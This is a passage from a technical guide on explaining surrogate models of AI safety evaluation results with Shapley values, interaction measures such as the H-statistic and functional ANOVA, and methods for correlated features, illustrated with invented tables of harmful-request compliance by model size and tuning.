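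Equal shares are defensible here, since the product needs every feature. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 extra points of risk in the first fever-and-cough tree, the most common answer was equal credit. Analysts can also compute SHAP interaction values, which report joint effects separately. But neither equal shares nor interaction values help someone who wants to know what to change. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2, the highest possible score, and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, although the positive Shapley value might suggest that raising x would help.

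The Shapley value correctly explains why this person scores above average, but evaluators often mistake that explanation for a prediction of whether a change would raise the score.

### Credit for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva reject Shapley explanations altogether. They look for minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which irrelevant features get credit and relevant ones get none. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, with any number of yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature can get more credit than a relevant one.

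The running example shows the mildest version of this problem, in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a model passes a safety test if it carries out fewer than 20% of harmful requests, and only large, tuned models pass. A small, tuned model would fail with or without tuning, so tuning is irrelevant to its result. The Shapley values for this model are still −0.375 for size and +0.125 for tuning. Tuning gets a positive value because the average pass rate is 0.25 across all models and 0.50 among tuned models.

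*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the cause is the formula's inclusion of sets of features that it should leave out. One reply is that the two approaches measure different things, since tuning does improve the chance of passing for models in general, and +0.125 reflects that. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) counters that a score of zero for a feature that is crucial to the prediction will mislead people, whatever the score is intended to mean.

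The reply seems adequate for most evaluation tables, because evaluators usually want to compare a model with other models, and the average is a sensible reference for that. The objection is stronger when the outcome is a pass or a fail and someone has to justify the verdict on one particular system. A minimal sufficient set is then probably the better explanation.

### Inferring what a change would do

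*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's share alone may not show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the prediction. If the model could be any function from a sufficiently rich class, no rule for deciding this from the share is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The result applies to SHAP and to any other method that satisfies completeness and gives each feature in an additive model the same share that it would get on its own.

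The proof works because the share also depends on predictions far from the row being explained. The analyst can fix any behaviour near the row, such as a steady rise, and then change the function elsewhere to give the share any value. A function that rises near the row can therefore have the same share as one that falls there.

The problem appears even in the balanced table, which is much simpler than the theorem requires. Large untuned models have a negative share for size, although switching from large to small would lower their rate of compliance with harmful requests by 10 percentage points. If that rate were 73.3% instead of 70%, their share for size would be zero, but the same switch would lower the rate by 13 points.

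The theorem describes the worst case, so ordinary surrogates may not behave this badly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising, because a linear summary can't capture a highly non-linear function. But Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five standard tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten neural networks for each. They used attributions to infer the direction of a feature's effect and whether the prediction was sensitive to the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the row sometimes did much better. None of these models was a boosted tree, so the failure rate for typical surrogates may differ.

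They recommend querying the model directly. For ten features of a reasonably smooth model, they calculate that about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect more than 90% of meaningful sensitivities without false alarms. An evaluator can do this with very little compute, because the surrogate is already on the computer. ICE lines for 40 rows and 100 grid points take 4,000 predictions per feature, and they show how the surrogate responds, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess from SHAP values.

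### Where the guarantees hold

Recent work has identified conditions under which a Shapley value supports a definite conclusion about the surrogate, including one about the value's sign. Chen and Guo fill in absent features from a single reference case. They prove that if moving a feature from its reference value to its actual value never lowers the prediction, whatever values the other features take, its share can't be negative. The same reasoning works for averages over many reference rows. In the balanced table, tuning lowers the rate for both sizes, and its shares have the right sign in every row. Size doesn't have a consistent effect, and its shares have the wrong sign for half the models.

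Another condition is that the function being explained is simple. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the prediction. SHAP values meet this definition when the function is known to be a shallow decision tree, but not when it could be any decision tree. The result is about single trees, and a boosted surrogate may add up hundreds, but it still suggests a reason to limit tree depth when doing so reduces accuracy only slightly.

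The axioms also assume that v(S) is a fixed number. A fitted surrogate meets this condition, but a chatbot that gives varying answers to the same prompt doesn't. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies Shapley values computed without a surrogate, by running a language model on parts of a prompt. If the analyst reruns the model each time a set comes up, the shares may not add up to the total. Reusing the first result for each set restores completeness, but any noise in that result stays in the shares.

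Mathematical guarantees don't ensure that people make better decisions, either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made the reviewers more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The reviewers were judging single cases, not looking for patterns across a table, so the effect on safety evaluators could differ.

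## How are interactions between features found?

In the balanced table, safety tuning lowers the harmful-compliance rate by 0.10 in small models and by 0.60 in large ones. The difference of 0.50 measures the interaction between size and tuning. Moving from small to large models changes the rate by +0.10 without tuning and −0.40 with it, which gives the same difference. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, note that if two features don't interact, the surrogate is the sum of a function that doesn't depend on the first feature and a function that doesn't depend on the second.

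To find an interaction between two features, an analyst has to examine the predictions of the whole surrogate. Finding trees that split on both features isn't enough because, as Friedman and Popescu point out, other trees in the sum can cancel the joint effect.

Two features interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Auditors of language models often check instead whether a combination does worse than each of its parts alone, which can happen without an interaction. For example, if a role-play prompt and a high temperature each add 0.10 to harmful compliance, and together they add 0.20, the combination is worse than either part but there is no interaction. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built 150 data sets from language models' answers about fictional people, keeping the effect of each identity attribute and removing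 every interaction. Tested in the usual way, the auditors' criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs of attribute values in each data set, while a test that compared each pair with the sum of its separate effects wrongly flagged an average of 0.09.

The choice matters in real audits too. On the answers of 13 open models, the usual criterion flagged about 52 feature pairs per model and the additive test about 22, with only about nine in common.

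### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) splits the surrogate's prediction into a constant, effects of single features, effects of pairs, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

*GRANITE* (2026) sets out the standard construction, which works by subtraction. The constant is the average prediction. A single feature's effect is its partial dependence minus the constant. A pair's effect is its two-way partial dependence minus the constant and the two single effects, and larger groups follow the same rule. The balanced table splits up like this:

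| Group | Constant | Size | Tuning | Interaction | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untuned | 0.475 | +0.075 | +0.175 | −0.125 | 0.60 |
| Large, untuned | 0.475 | −0.075 | +0.175 | +0.125 | 0.70 |
| Small, tuned | 0.475 | +0.075 | −0.175 | +0.125 | 0.50 |
| Large, tuned | 0.475 | −0.075 | −0.175 | −0.125 | 0.10 |

The constant and the two single effects add up to the predictions of the surrogate with one split per tree, and the interaction column equals that surrogate's error.

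When the features are independent, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the predictions. In the example, size accounts for 11% of the variance, tuning for 59% and their interaction for 30%. When features are correlated, the usual formula does not isolate pure interactions, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains, so the decomposition needs a more general definition. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) works out the decomposition for cases where all features are categorical, as both are in the example.

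### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic condenses the interaction between two features j and k into one number. Fⱼₖ is their two-way partial dependence, and Fⱼ and Fₖ are their separate partial dependence functions, all shifted to average zero over the n rows:

H² = Σᵢ [Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − Fⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − Fₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ Fⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

H² is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. The groups in the balanced table are equally large, so each sum needs only one term per group. The numerator is 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625, the denominator is 0.125² + 0.225² + 0.025² + 0.375² = 0.2075, and H² is about 0.30. Its square root, H, is 0.55, so readers need to know which of the two is reported.

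A second version of the statistic measures whether a feature interacts with any other feature. It compares the full prediction with the feature's own partial dependence plus the joint partial dependence of all the other features. An analyst with ten features can compute these ten values first, then test only the pairs that include a feature with a high value.

The value of H² also depends on the mix of rows. On the lopsided table, the same surrogate gives 0.09, because the sums run over the actual rows and 36 of the 40 models belong to two groups. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) instead computes the interaction on a grid and weights each feature value by how common it is on its own, which would give 0.30 for both tables.

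A small denominator causes a worse problem. Suppose the surrogate has fitted noise in two irrelevant columns, such as the licence and the month of release. As a result, the surrogate adds 0.001 to the predicted rate for two of the four combinations and subtracts 0.001 for the other two. Neither column has any effect on its own, so the whole joint effect is interaction and H² is 1, the highest possible value. A ranking by H² would put this pair above size and tuning.

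*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) applied the H-statistic to boosted trees fitted to simulated data. The statistic missed the real interaction and was highest for two pairs of irrelevant features. Gao and Sun tested boosted trees on 12 simulated functions with 10,000 rows each. On average, the 15 pairs with the highest H² included 48% of the real interactions, and ranking pairs by the numerator alone raised this to 88%. Dividing by the joint effect lowers the scores of pairs whose features matter on their own, and the real interactions in these functions involved such features.

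Friedman and Popescu had warned that an interaction can have a high H² but little influence. To measure influence, they suggest dividing by the variance of all the surrogate's predictions, which lowers the noise pair's score from 1 to 0.00002. Safety evaluators will nearly always want this version or the size of the interaction in percentage points.

### How large would the statistic be by chance?

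A surrogate fits some noise, so even the numerator is rarely zero. (Correlated features can create false interactions as well.) To find out what values to expect without any real interaction, Friedman and Popescu generate artificial data:

1. Fit an additive surrogate, for example with one split per tree.
2. Shuffle its errors among the rows and add them to its predictions. The result is a set of outcomes with realistic noise and no interactions.
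3. Fit the full surrogate to these outcomes and compute H².
4. Repeat many times, and see how often the artificial values reach the real one.

In the balanced table, the additive surrogate is off by 0.125 in every group, and shuffling spreads these errors randomly over the table. If the full surrogate learns each group's average, H² is below 0.05 in more than 95% of the artificial data sets. H² for the real data is 0.30, far above that range.

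Step 2 needs to keep the separate effects. Shuffling the outcomes would be simpler, but it removes those effects along with the interactions. Rahul and colleagues traced most of the false alarms in their audit data to this kind of shuffle. When they kept the separate effects, the worse-than-each-part criterion produced only 0.03 false flags per data set. But it was still a poor measure of interaction, because it detected 32% of the interactions that the team had planted in the data, while the distance from the additive prediction detected 84%.

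Testing many pairs takes many refits. With B artificial data sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), and a correction for multiple tests requires p-values far below 0.05. By Gao and Sun's formula, ten features, which form 45 pairs, require about 4,000 refits before any pair can pass. With 40 rows, this is feasible because each refit is very quick. For 1,225 pairs and 20,000 rows, Gao and Sun estimate that keeping three interactions would take 63,000 refits, or about five days of computing.

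Their own method, LENS, needs only two fits. It trains two surrogates on separate parts of the data and checks whether the second reproduces the interaction pattern of the first. On French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction in the first surrogate was between a car's age and its brand, and the second surrogate reproduced 78% of the pattern. The interaction between age and region ranked fifth, but only 3% of it reappeared. A ranking alone would have kept both interactions. LENS also sets aside a third part of the data for the test, so a table of 40 models would be split into parts of about 13 models each. It's better suited to tables with thousands of test items.

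### SHAP interaction values

The H-statistic describes the whole table. SHAP interaction values do the same job for a single row. For each pair of features, they measure how much knowing both changes the expected prediction beyond what each one changes separately, averaged over the sets of other features that the analyst might already know. With only two features there is nothing to average. For a large, tuned model the interaction is:

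0.10 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.475 = −0.125

The software stores the results in a square matrix and splits each interaction equally between the two features, so −0.0625 appears twice. The diagonal holds the rest of each feature's Shapley value, −0.075 for size and −0.175 for tuning, which are the single effects from the functional ANOVA table. In general, a feature's Shapley value is its single effect plus half of each pair effect it belongs to, a third of each three-way effect, and so on. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) describes this link in detail.

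This explains why size had a misleading Shapley value in large untuned models. The value of −0.0125 combined an effect of −0.075 with half of an interaction of +0.125. Separating the two lets us calculate the effect of a change. Switching such a model from large to small changes the size part by +0.15 and the interaction part by −0.25, so its rate falls by 0.10, which is correct.

### Interactions among three or more features

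When three features work together, an explanation that scores only single features and pairs has to include the three-way effect in those scores. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Faith-Shap* that the natural extensions of Shapley's axioms don't determine a unique way to do this, so researchers have proposed several.

The Shapley interaction index, the oldest of those compared here, adds pair effects to the ordinary Shapley values without adjusting them, so the effects usually sum to the wrong total. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values correct this by adjusting the effects of smaller groups of features. They are the ordinary Shapley values at n = 1, SHAP interaction values at n = 2, and a complete decomposition when n equals the number of features.

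*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) also preserves the total. In an explanation with pairs, each single feature gets only the change it causes when added first, and the pairs get all interaction effects, including those among three or more features. Faith-Shap uses regression to find the single and pair effects whose sums come closest to the expected predictions across all sets of features, while matching the full prediction exactly.

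Suppose harmful compliance is 0.60 higher when a model is large, is untuned and receives a role-play prompt, and that one or two of these conditions have no effect without the rest. Measured from a small, tuned model with a plain prompt, the indices give:

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| n-Shapley values (n = 2) | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
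| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The −0.10 looks odd, because none of the conditions ever lowers compliance. Shapley-Taylor avoids this, but its numbers imply that any two conditions together add 0.20, when they actually add nothing. With Faith-Shap, two conditions seem to add 0.10 and one seems to subtract 0.10. Its total squared error is half as large. (Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree in this example but can differ when there are more features.)

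Analysts can often avoid choosing between indices. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if the surrogate contains no interactions beyond pairs, all three indices that preserve the total recover its single-feature and pairwise parts exactly. Limiting each tree to two features guarantees that the surrogate has no larger interactions, and it's worth trying if the surrogate still predicts about as well as it does without the limit.

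### Software

The widely used shap package computes one kind of pairwise interaction, and only for tree-based surrogates. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python package that handles groups of any size and includes all the indices in the table above. It has a fast method for trees from scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM, and can compute exact values for any surrogate with few features. Most Shapley packages fill in absent features from their overall distribution, whereas the R package described in *shapr* (2025) focuses on filling them in based on the features that are present.

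When there are many features, software has to estimate interactions from a sample of feature sets. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes existing estimators as either inaccurate or too slow, and uses trees as stand-ins to avoid this problem. Evaluation tables seldom have enough features for the problem to matter.

In Gao and Sun's tests, tree-based SHAP scores did about as well as the H-statistic's numerator at ranking pairs of features over a whole table, and found 87% of the real interactions. The R package gbm computes the H-statistic itself, but analysts should check which denominator their software uses before trusting a ranking.

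### Splitting the table where curves diverge

A developer who learns that size interacts with tuning still needs a response curve for models like their own. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, search for groups of rows in which the individual curves agree. Their method, GADGET, can work with several kinds of curve. With ICE lines it runs as follows:

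1. Shift each line so that it averages zero.
2. At each grid value, add up the squared distances between the lines and their average.
3. Try every possible split on every candidate feature, and choose the one that reduces this sum the most.
4. Repeat within each part until further splits gain little.

In the balanced table, every shifted line for size is 0.125 away from the average at both sizes, so the sum of squared distances over the 40 models is 1.25. Splitting the models by tuning reduces this sum to zero. It also replaces the single falling curve with a rising curve for untuned models and a steeper falling curve for tuned models.

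Herbinger and colleagues also simulated 500 rows in which a feature had a slope of +3 or −3, depending on whether another feature was above or below zero. GADGET split the data at −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the disagreement between the lines.

GADGET can use Shapley values in place of ICE lines, but Shapley values dilute interactions among many features. In a simulation with interactions of up to four features, GADGET with ICE lines made the correct second round of splits in 90% of runs with boosted trees. With Shapley values computed once at the start, it did so in only 10%. Recomputing them within each group raised the rate to 87%.

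A search over all possible splits will also find some that reflect noise. The same team therefore proposes shuffling the outcomes and refitting the surrogate before splitting, and keeping only features whose lines differ from each other more than in 95% of the shuffled data sets. Their measure of this difference leaves out the features' separate effects, so shuffling the outcomes is less of a problem here than it was in the persona audit. They still call it a detection procedure and not a formal test, because it can raise too many false alarms when features are strongly dependent. The p-values in *SAILS* (2026), a newer method based on local effects, are also heuristic, because the underlying test assumes random noise, which a surrogate's predictions don't have.

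In several simulations, Herbinger and colleagues required at least 40 rows in each group, as many as the whole invented table contains. With a few dozen models, it's probably safer to choose one split in advance, such as tuned versus untuned, than to search for the best one.

### Interactions depend on the scale

Suppose a model carries out 11.9% of harmful requests, which corresponds to log-odds of −2. A role-play prompt and a high temperature each add one unit of log-odds. Either one alone raises the rate to 26.9%, and both together raise it to 50%. There is no interaction in log-odds, but there is one in probability:

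0.500 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.119 = 0.081

Together, the two changes add 8 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction becomes negative if we compare ratios, which *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* also lists as a standard scale. Each change alone multiplies the rate by 2.26, so together they would multiply it by 5.09 if they didn't interact, but they multiply it by only 4.19. The same four rates can therefore show a positive interaction, none, or a negative one, depending on the scale.

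Some interactions can't be removed by any rescaling that preserves the order of the values. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. Size and tuning interact in this way. For them to be additive, the change from 0.60 to 0.70 would have to equal the change from 0.50 to 0.10 on the new scale, which is impossible because the first would still be an increase and the second a decrease. An interaction that reverses a feature's effect is therefore stronger evidence than one that only changes its strength.

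Coarse scoring can create interactions too. When Rahul and colleagues rounded their artificial answers to a four- or five-point scale, about 3 of the 738 pairs departed noticeably from additivity, even though the unrounded answers contained no interactions. The same could happen when graders rate how harmful a response is from 1 to 5.

The right scale depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Probabilities are best for estimating how many harmful requests a system will carry out or a safeguard will prevent, because they convert directly into counts. Many epidemiologists prefer the additive scale for similar reasons. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* gives the example of smoking and asbestos, which together cause more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects. Reducing either one also reduces the risk attributable to the other.

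Ratios are better for testing whether successive safeguards work independently. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends a multiplicative model when risk factors act in stages, and layers of protection are similar. Suppose the rate of harmful compliance is 0.60, an input filter halves it, and safety tuning cuts it to a fifth. The filter alone gives 0.30, tuning alone gives 0.12, and both give 0.06. Tuning lowers the rate by 0.48 without the filter and only 0.24 with it, as if the filter made tuning less effective. The ratio is the same in both cases, because tuning removes 80% of the harmful compliance that would otherwise occur. A developer deciding whether tuning is worth adding to the filter still needs to know the absolute reduction of 0.24.

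Log-odds are useful when rates are close to 0% or 100%. If a model already complies with 95% of harmful requests, a jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's refusals) can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, but it can raise a 50% rate by up to 50. Comparing log-odds is therefore a better way to judge whether the prompt is equally strong against both models.

As with partial dependence and Shapley values, the analyst must first convert the surrogate's predictions to the chosen scale. If the predictions stay in log-odds, H² and the SHAP interaction values for the role-play prompt and the temperature will be zero, and the analyst will miss the extra 8 percentage points of harmful compliance.

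## What goes wrong when features are correlated?

In the balanced table, a model's size is unrelated to whether it has had safety tuning. This is rarely true of released models. Budgets, training sets and safety work have all grown over the same few years, so many columns of an evaluation table increase together. Their effects are then hard to tell apart, and partial dependence and SHAP can produce very different results for the same table.

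### Why features of released models move together

Some features are correlated because one is calculated from the others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models and calculated each model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Log compute is therefore the sum of log parameters, log training tokens and a constant, so a linear regression that includes all three logs can't separate their effects.

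Release date is correlated with all of them. In the same data, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold between the first period (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *From Parameters to Performance* that the amount of training text grew too, from 1 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA model to 2 trillion for its successor and about 15 trillion for the latest models they cover. They predicted the benchmark scores of open models with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and found that size and release date mattered most. But release date could rank high because of better training methods, more text or both.

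Developers add a further link, because they tend to treat all their models alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models from the same family refuse and comply in similar ways, even across several generations and sizes, while families differ more from each other. A column for the developer therefore carries information about safety tuning, whether or not the table has a column for that. Fine-tuned models also inherit their training data. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models that lie behind 770 entries on one public leaderboard. (Such related rows also make the sample smaller than it looks, a problem for a later section.)

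Few papers report how strongly these features are correlated. One that does, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), found low collinearity, meaning that none of its model features was close to a linear combination of the others. It includes many models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, at several sizes, which weakens the correlation between size and tuning. The correlations between features thus depend partly on which models the evaluator tests.

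Strong correlation between features can make their effects hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a simple regression on compute and release date to estimate how fast training methods improve. The result was a fall of about 20-fold a year in the compute needed for a given capability, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. The paper warns that better methods and greater compute probably arrived together, so it's hard to say which raised capability more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the apparent effect of time may be an effect of compute. Its extrapolation attributes most progress in training methods between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

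*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer ones committed fewer violations (the rank correlation with release date was −0.61). Its regression on 45 open models included size, release date and a separate baseline for each model family. Size and date had effects of similar strength, and family explained almost none of the remaining variation. Yet the paper concludes that family-level factors matter more than size, because Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters. Perhaps the families were released at different times, so the date variable absorbs some of the effect of what their developers did.

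Each company releases its models at particular times, so Mertens and colleagues tested whether they were confusing the effect of the company with the effect of the release date. They replaced their three broad release periods with quarters, and then with smooth trends, and the companies' estimated advantages stayed similar. This is reassuring for their 809 models, but an evaluator with 40 models can't assume the same.

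### The lopsided table

In the lopsided table of 40 invented models, 36 are either small and untuned or large and tuned. The correlation between size and tuning is 0.8.

Partial dependence shrinks the raw gap between small and large models from 0.43 to 0.15, but it relies heavily on very few rows. Each of the two large untuned models counts for 25% of the curve's value for large models, while each of the 18 large tuned models counts for less than 3%. The two small tuned models have the same weight in the value for small models, so four models account for half the weight in the curve.

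Suppose the two large untuned models had scored 0.50 instead of 0.70, perhaps because they happened to come from a careful developer. The partial dependence for large models would drop from 0.40 to 0.30, and the apparent benefit of size would grow from 0.15 to 0.25. The raw average for large models would barely move, from 0.16 to 0.14. The analyst has to choose between a stable number that mixes two effects and an unstable one that separates them. (Whether either gap is causal is a question for a later section.)

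### Predictions for models that nobody has tested

Without those four models, size and tuning always go together in the remaining 36, and a tree needs only one split to fit the table perfectly. The partial dependence curve for size is flat at 0.35 if the tree splits on tuning, but falls from 0.60 to 0.10 if it splits on size. Testing the two trees on held-out models won't distinguish them, because those models also belong to the two groups that both trees predict correctly. The curves differ only because the trees make different predictions for large untuned and small tuned models, and the table contains neither.

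This problem, called extrapolation, affects every method that changes one feature and leaves the others alone. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. To judge the importance of pregnancy, such methods evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They mainly criticize permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much worse the predictions become. In one simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two features, which had a correlation of 0.9. They fitted random forests to 200 rows. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended little on the irrelevant feature. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, each tree reused its prediction from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it had split on. Shuffling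 moved many rows into those corners, so the predictions changed and the irrelevant feature seemed to matter. Neural networks failed in a different way, with predictions in the empty corners that varied widely from one fit to the next.

Another simulation had ten features, two of them correlated. Permutation importance often ranked these two above three independent features that had larger true effects. In small samples, some with as few as 100 rows, even a weak correlation could cause this. More data eliminated the problem when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

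A linear regression ranked the features correctly whether or not they were correlated. It extends the same straight line to feature combinations with no data, and in these simulations that line was right. The problem therefore arises only when the features are correlated and the surrogate is flexible, as boosted trees are. It seems worth fitting a simple regression as well. If the regression and the boosted trees disagree about a feature, the analyst should check how many real models lie near the combinations in question.

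One partial fix is to draw each ICE line only over values plausible for that row. But Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging these shortened lines, because one feature would then get credit for changes that came from another. In the lopsided table, shortening every line to its model's actual size would bring back the raw averages of 0.59 and 0.16.

### Marginal or conditional Shapley values

Of the two rules for filling in absent features, the marginal one uses their overall distribution and the conditional one takes account of the features that are present. (Many papers call the two "interventional" and "observational".)

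Take a large, tuned model in the lopsided table. Its rate is 0.10 and the average over the table is 0.375, so the features have to share −0.275. If the analyst knows only that the model is large, the marginal rule gives an expected rate of 0.40, because it treats half of all models as untuned. The conditional rule gives 0.16, because only a tenth of *large* models are untuned. For a model known only to be tuned, the two expected rates are 0.30 and 0.14. The shares follow as before:

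| Method | Share of size | Share of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.0875 | −0.1875 |
| Conditional | −0.1275 | −0.1475 |
| TreeSHAP default, tree splits on size first | −0.2075 | −0.0675 |
| TreeSHAP default, tree splits on tuning first | −0.0075 | −0.2675 |

By default, TreeSHAP weights each branch by the number of training rows that reach it, which gives conditional results for features low in the tree and marginal results for features near the top. The two trees in the example make identical predictions, but size gets three quarters of the credit in one and almost none in the other. These differences will partly average out in a surrogate with hundreds of trees, but an analyst with correlated features should still give the software a set of background rows so that it uses the marginal rule throughout.

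For the two large untuned models, which have a rate of 0.70, the sign of size's share depends on the rule. The share is +0.0375 under the marginal rule and −0.0625 under the conditional one. The conditional share is negative because large models are usually tuned and safe, although these two are not.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but used the marginal rule as an approximation because it is easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal rule is the correct one. A surrogate's inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does, the analyst should set it and leave the others as they would otherwise be, as the marginal rule does. This argument applies only to the surrogate's inputs. It doesn't assume that anyone could make a real model larger without changing its tuning,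 so a marginal share doesn't estimate what would happen if someone did.

Their main evidence against the conditional rule is that it credits features that the surrogate ignores. In their example, two yes-or-no features always have the same value and the function returns the first, but the second still gets half the credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a version in which the two features agree with probability p. The ignored feature's share of the credit is then p − ½, which is half the correlation between the features.

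The lopsided table fits this pattern with p = 0.9. The earlier surrogate, which has a single split on tuning, predicts 0.61 for untuned models and 0.14 for tuned ones. For a large, tuned model, the conditional rule attributes −0.094 of the total −0.235 (40%) to size, while the marginal rule attributes none of it to size.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend the conditional rule, arguing that treating dependent features as independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises their side, the marginal rule relies on predictions for cases that never occur in the data, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large shares. In the table of 36 models, for example, the tree that splits on tuning and the tree that splits on size both fit perfectly.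 Yet for a large, tuned model, the marginal share of size is zero with the first tree and −0.25 with the second. The conditional share is −0.125 with either.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They tested this on both earlier examples, the bank and the biology laboratory. For loan applicants, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some features that the model hardly used too high. For the genes, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a regression that keeps only a few of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, since it also gave credit to genes that the regression had dropped in favour of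 correlated ones.

Switching to a regression that spreads its weight over correlated genes gave a similar benefit without the conditional rule. An evaluator could do the same with a surrogate, for example by averaging many trees, each trained on only some of the columns.

Credit for an ignored feature can also be useful. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts deaths within five years, and the conditional rule still gave it credit because it is correlated with waist size and other features in the model. They suggest using such credit to detect hidden reliance on a sensitive attribute. In an evaluation table, the same check could detect that a surrogate still separates the models largely by developer, even without a developer column.

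Safety evaluators care about the process behind the data, so the conditional rule suits them better for listing features to investigate. It can't show which feature on the list is responsible, because it spreads credit among correlated features by design. It's also hard to apply to small tables. With ten features and 40 rows, few models match any given combination of known features, so the analyst has to assume a shape for the joint distribution, such as a normal distribution. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) mentions another option, building causal knowledge into the calculation, but the evaluator needs to have that knowledge first. An evaluator can usually compute both versions, and a large difference between them is a sign that the ranking depends on correlation.

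### Accumulated local effects

For response curves, Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a method that changes each row only slightly. It produces an accumulated local effects (ALE) curve as follows:

1. Cut the feature's range into intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, predict the outcome with the feature at the interval's upper edge and at its lower edge, and take the difference.
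3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, and shift the curve so that it averages zero.

As a formula:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the edges of interval k, nₖ is the number of rows in it, and cᵢ holds the other features of row i. The first sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the second covers the rows in interval k.

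Each row moves only to the edge of its own interval, so the surrogate rarely has to predict for an unrealistic combination of features. Both predictions for a row use the same values of the other features, so the separate effects of those features cancel out. Averaging the predictions for rows near a given value would also avoid extrapolation, but it would mix in the effects of correlated features, as the raw averages in the lopsided table do.

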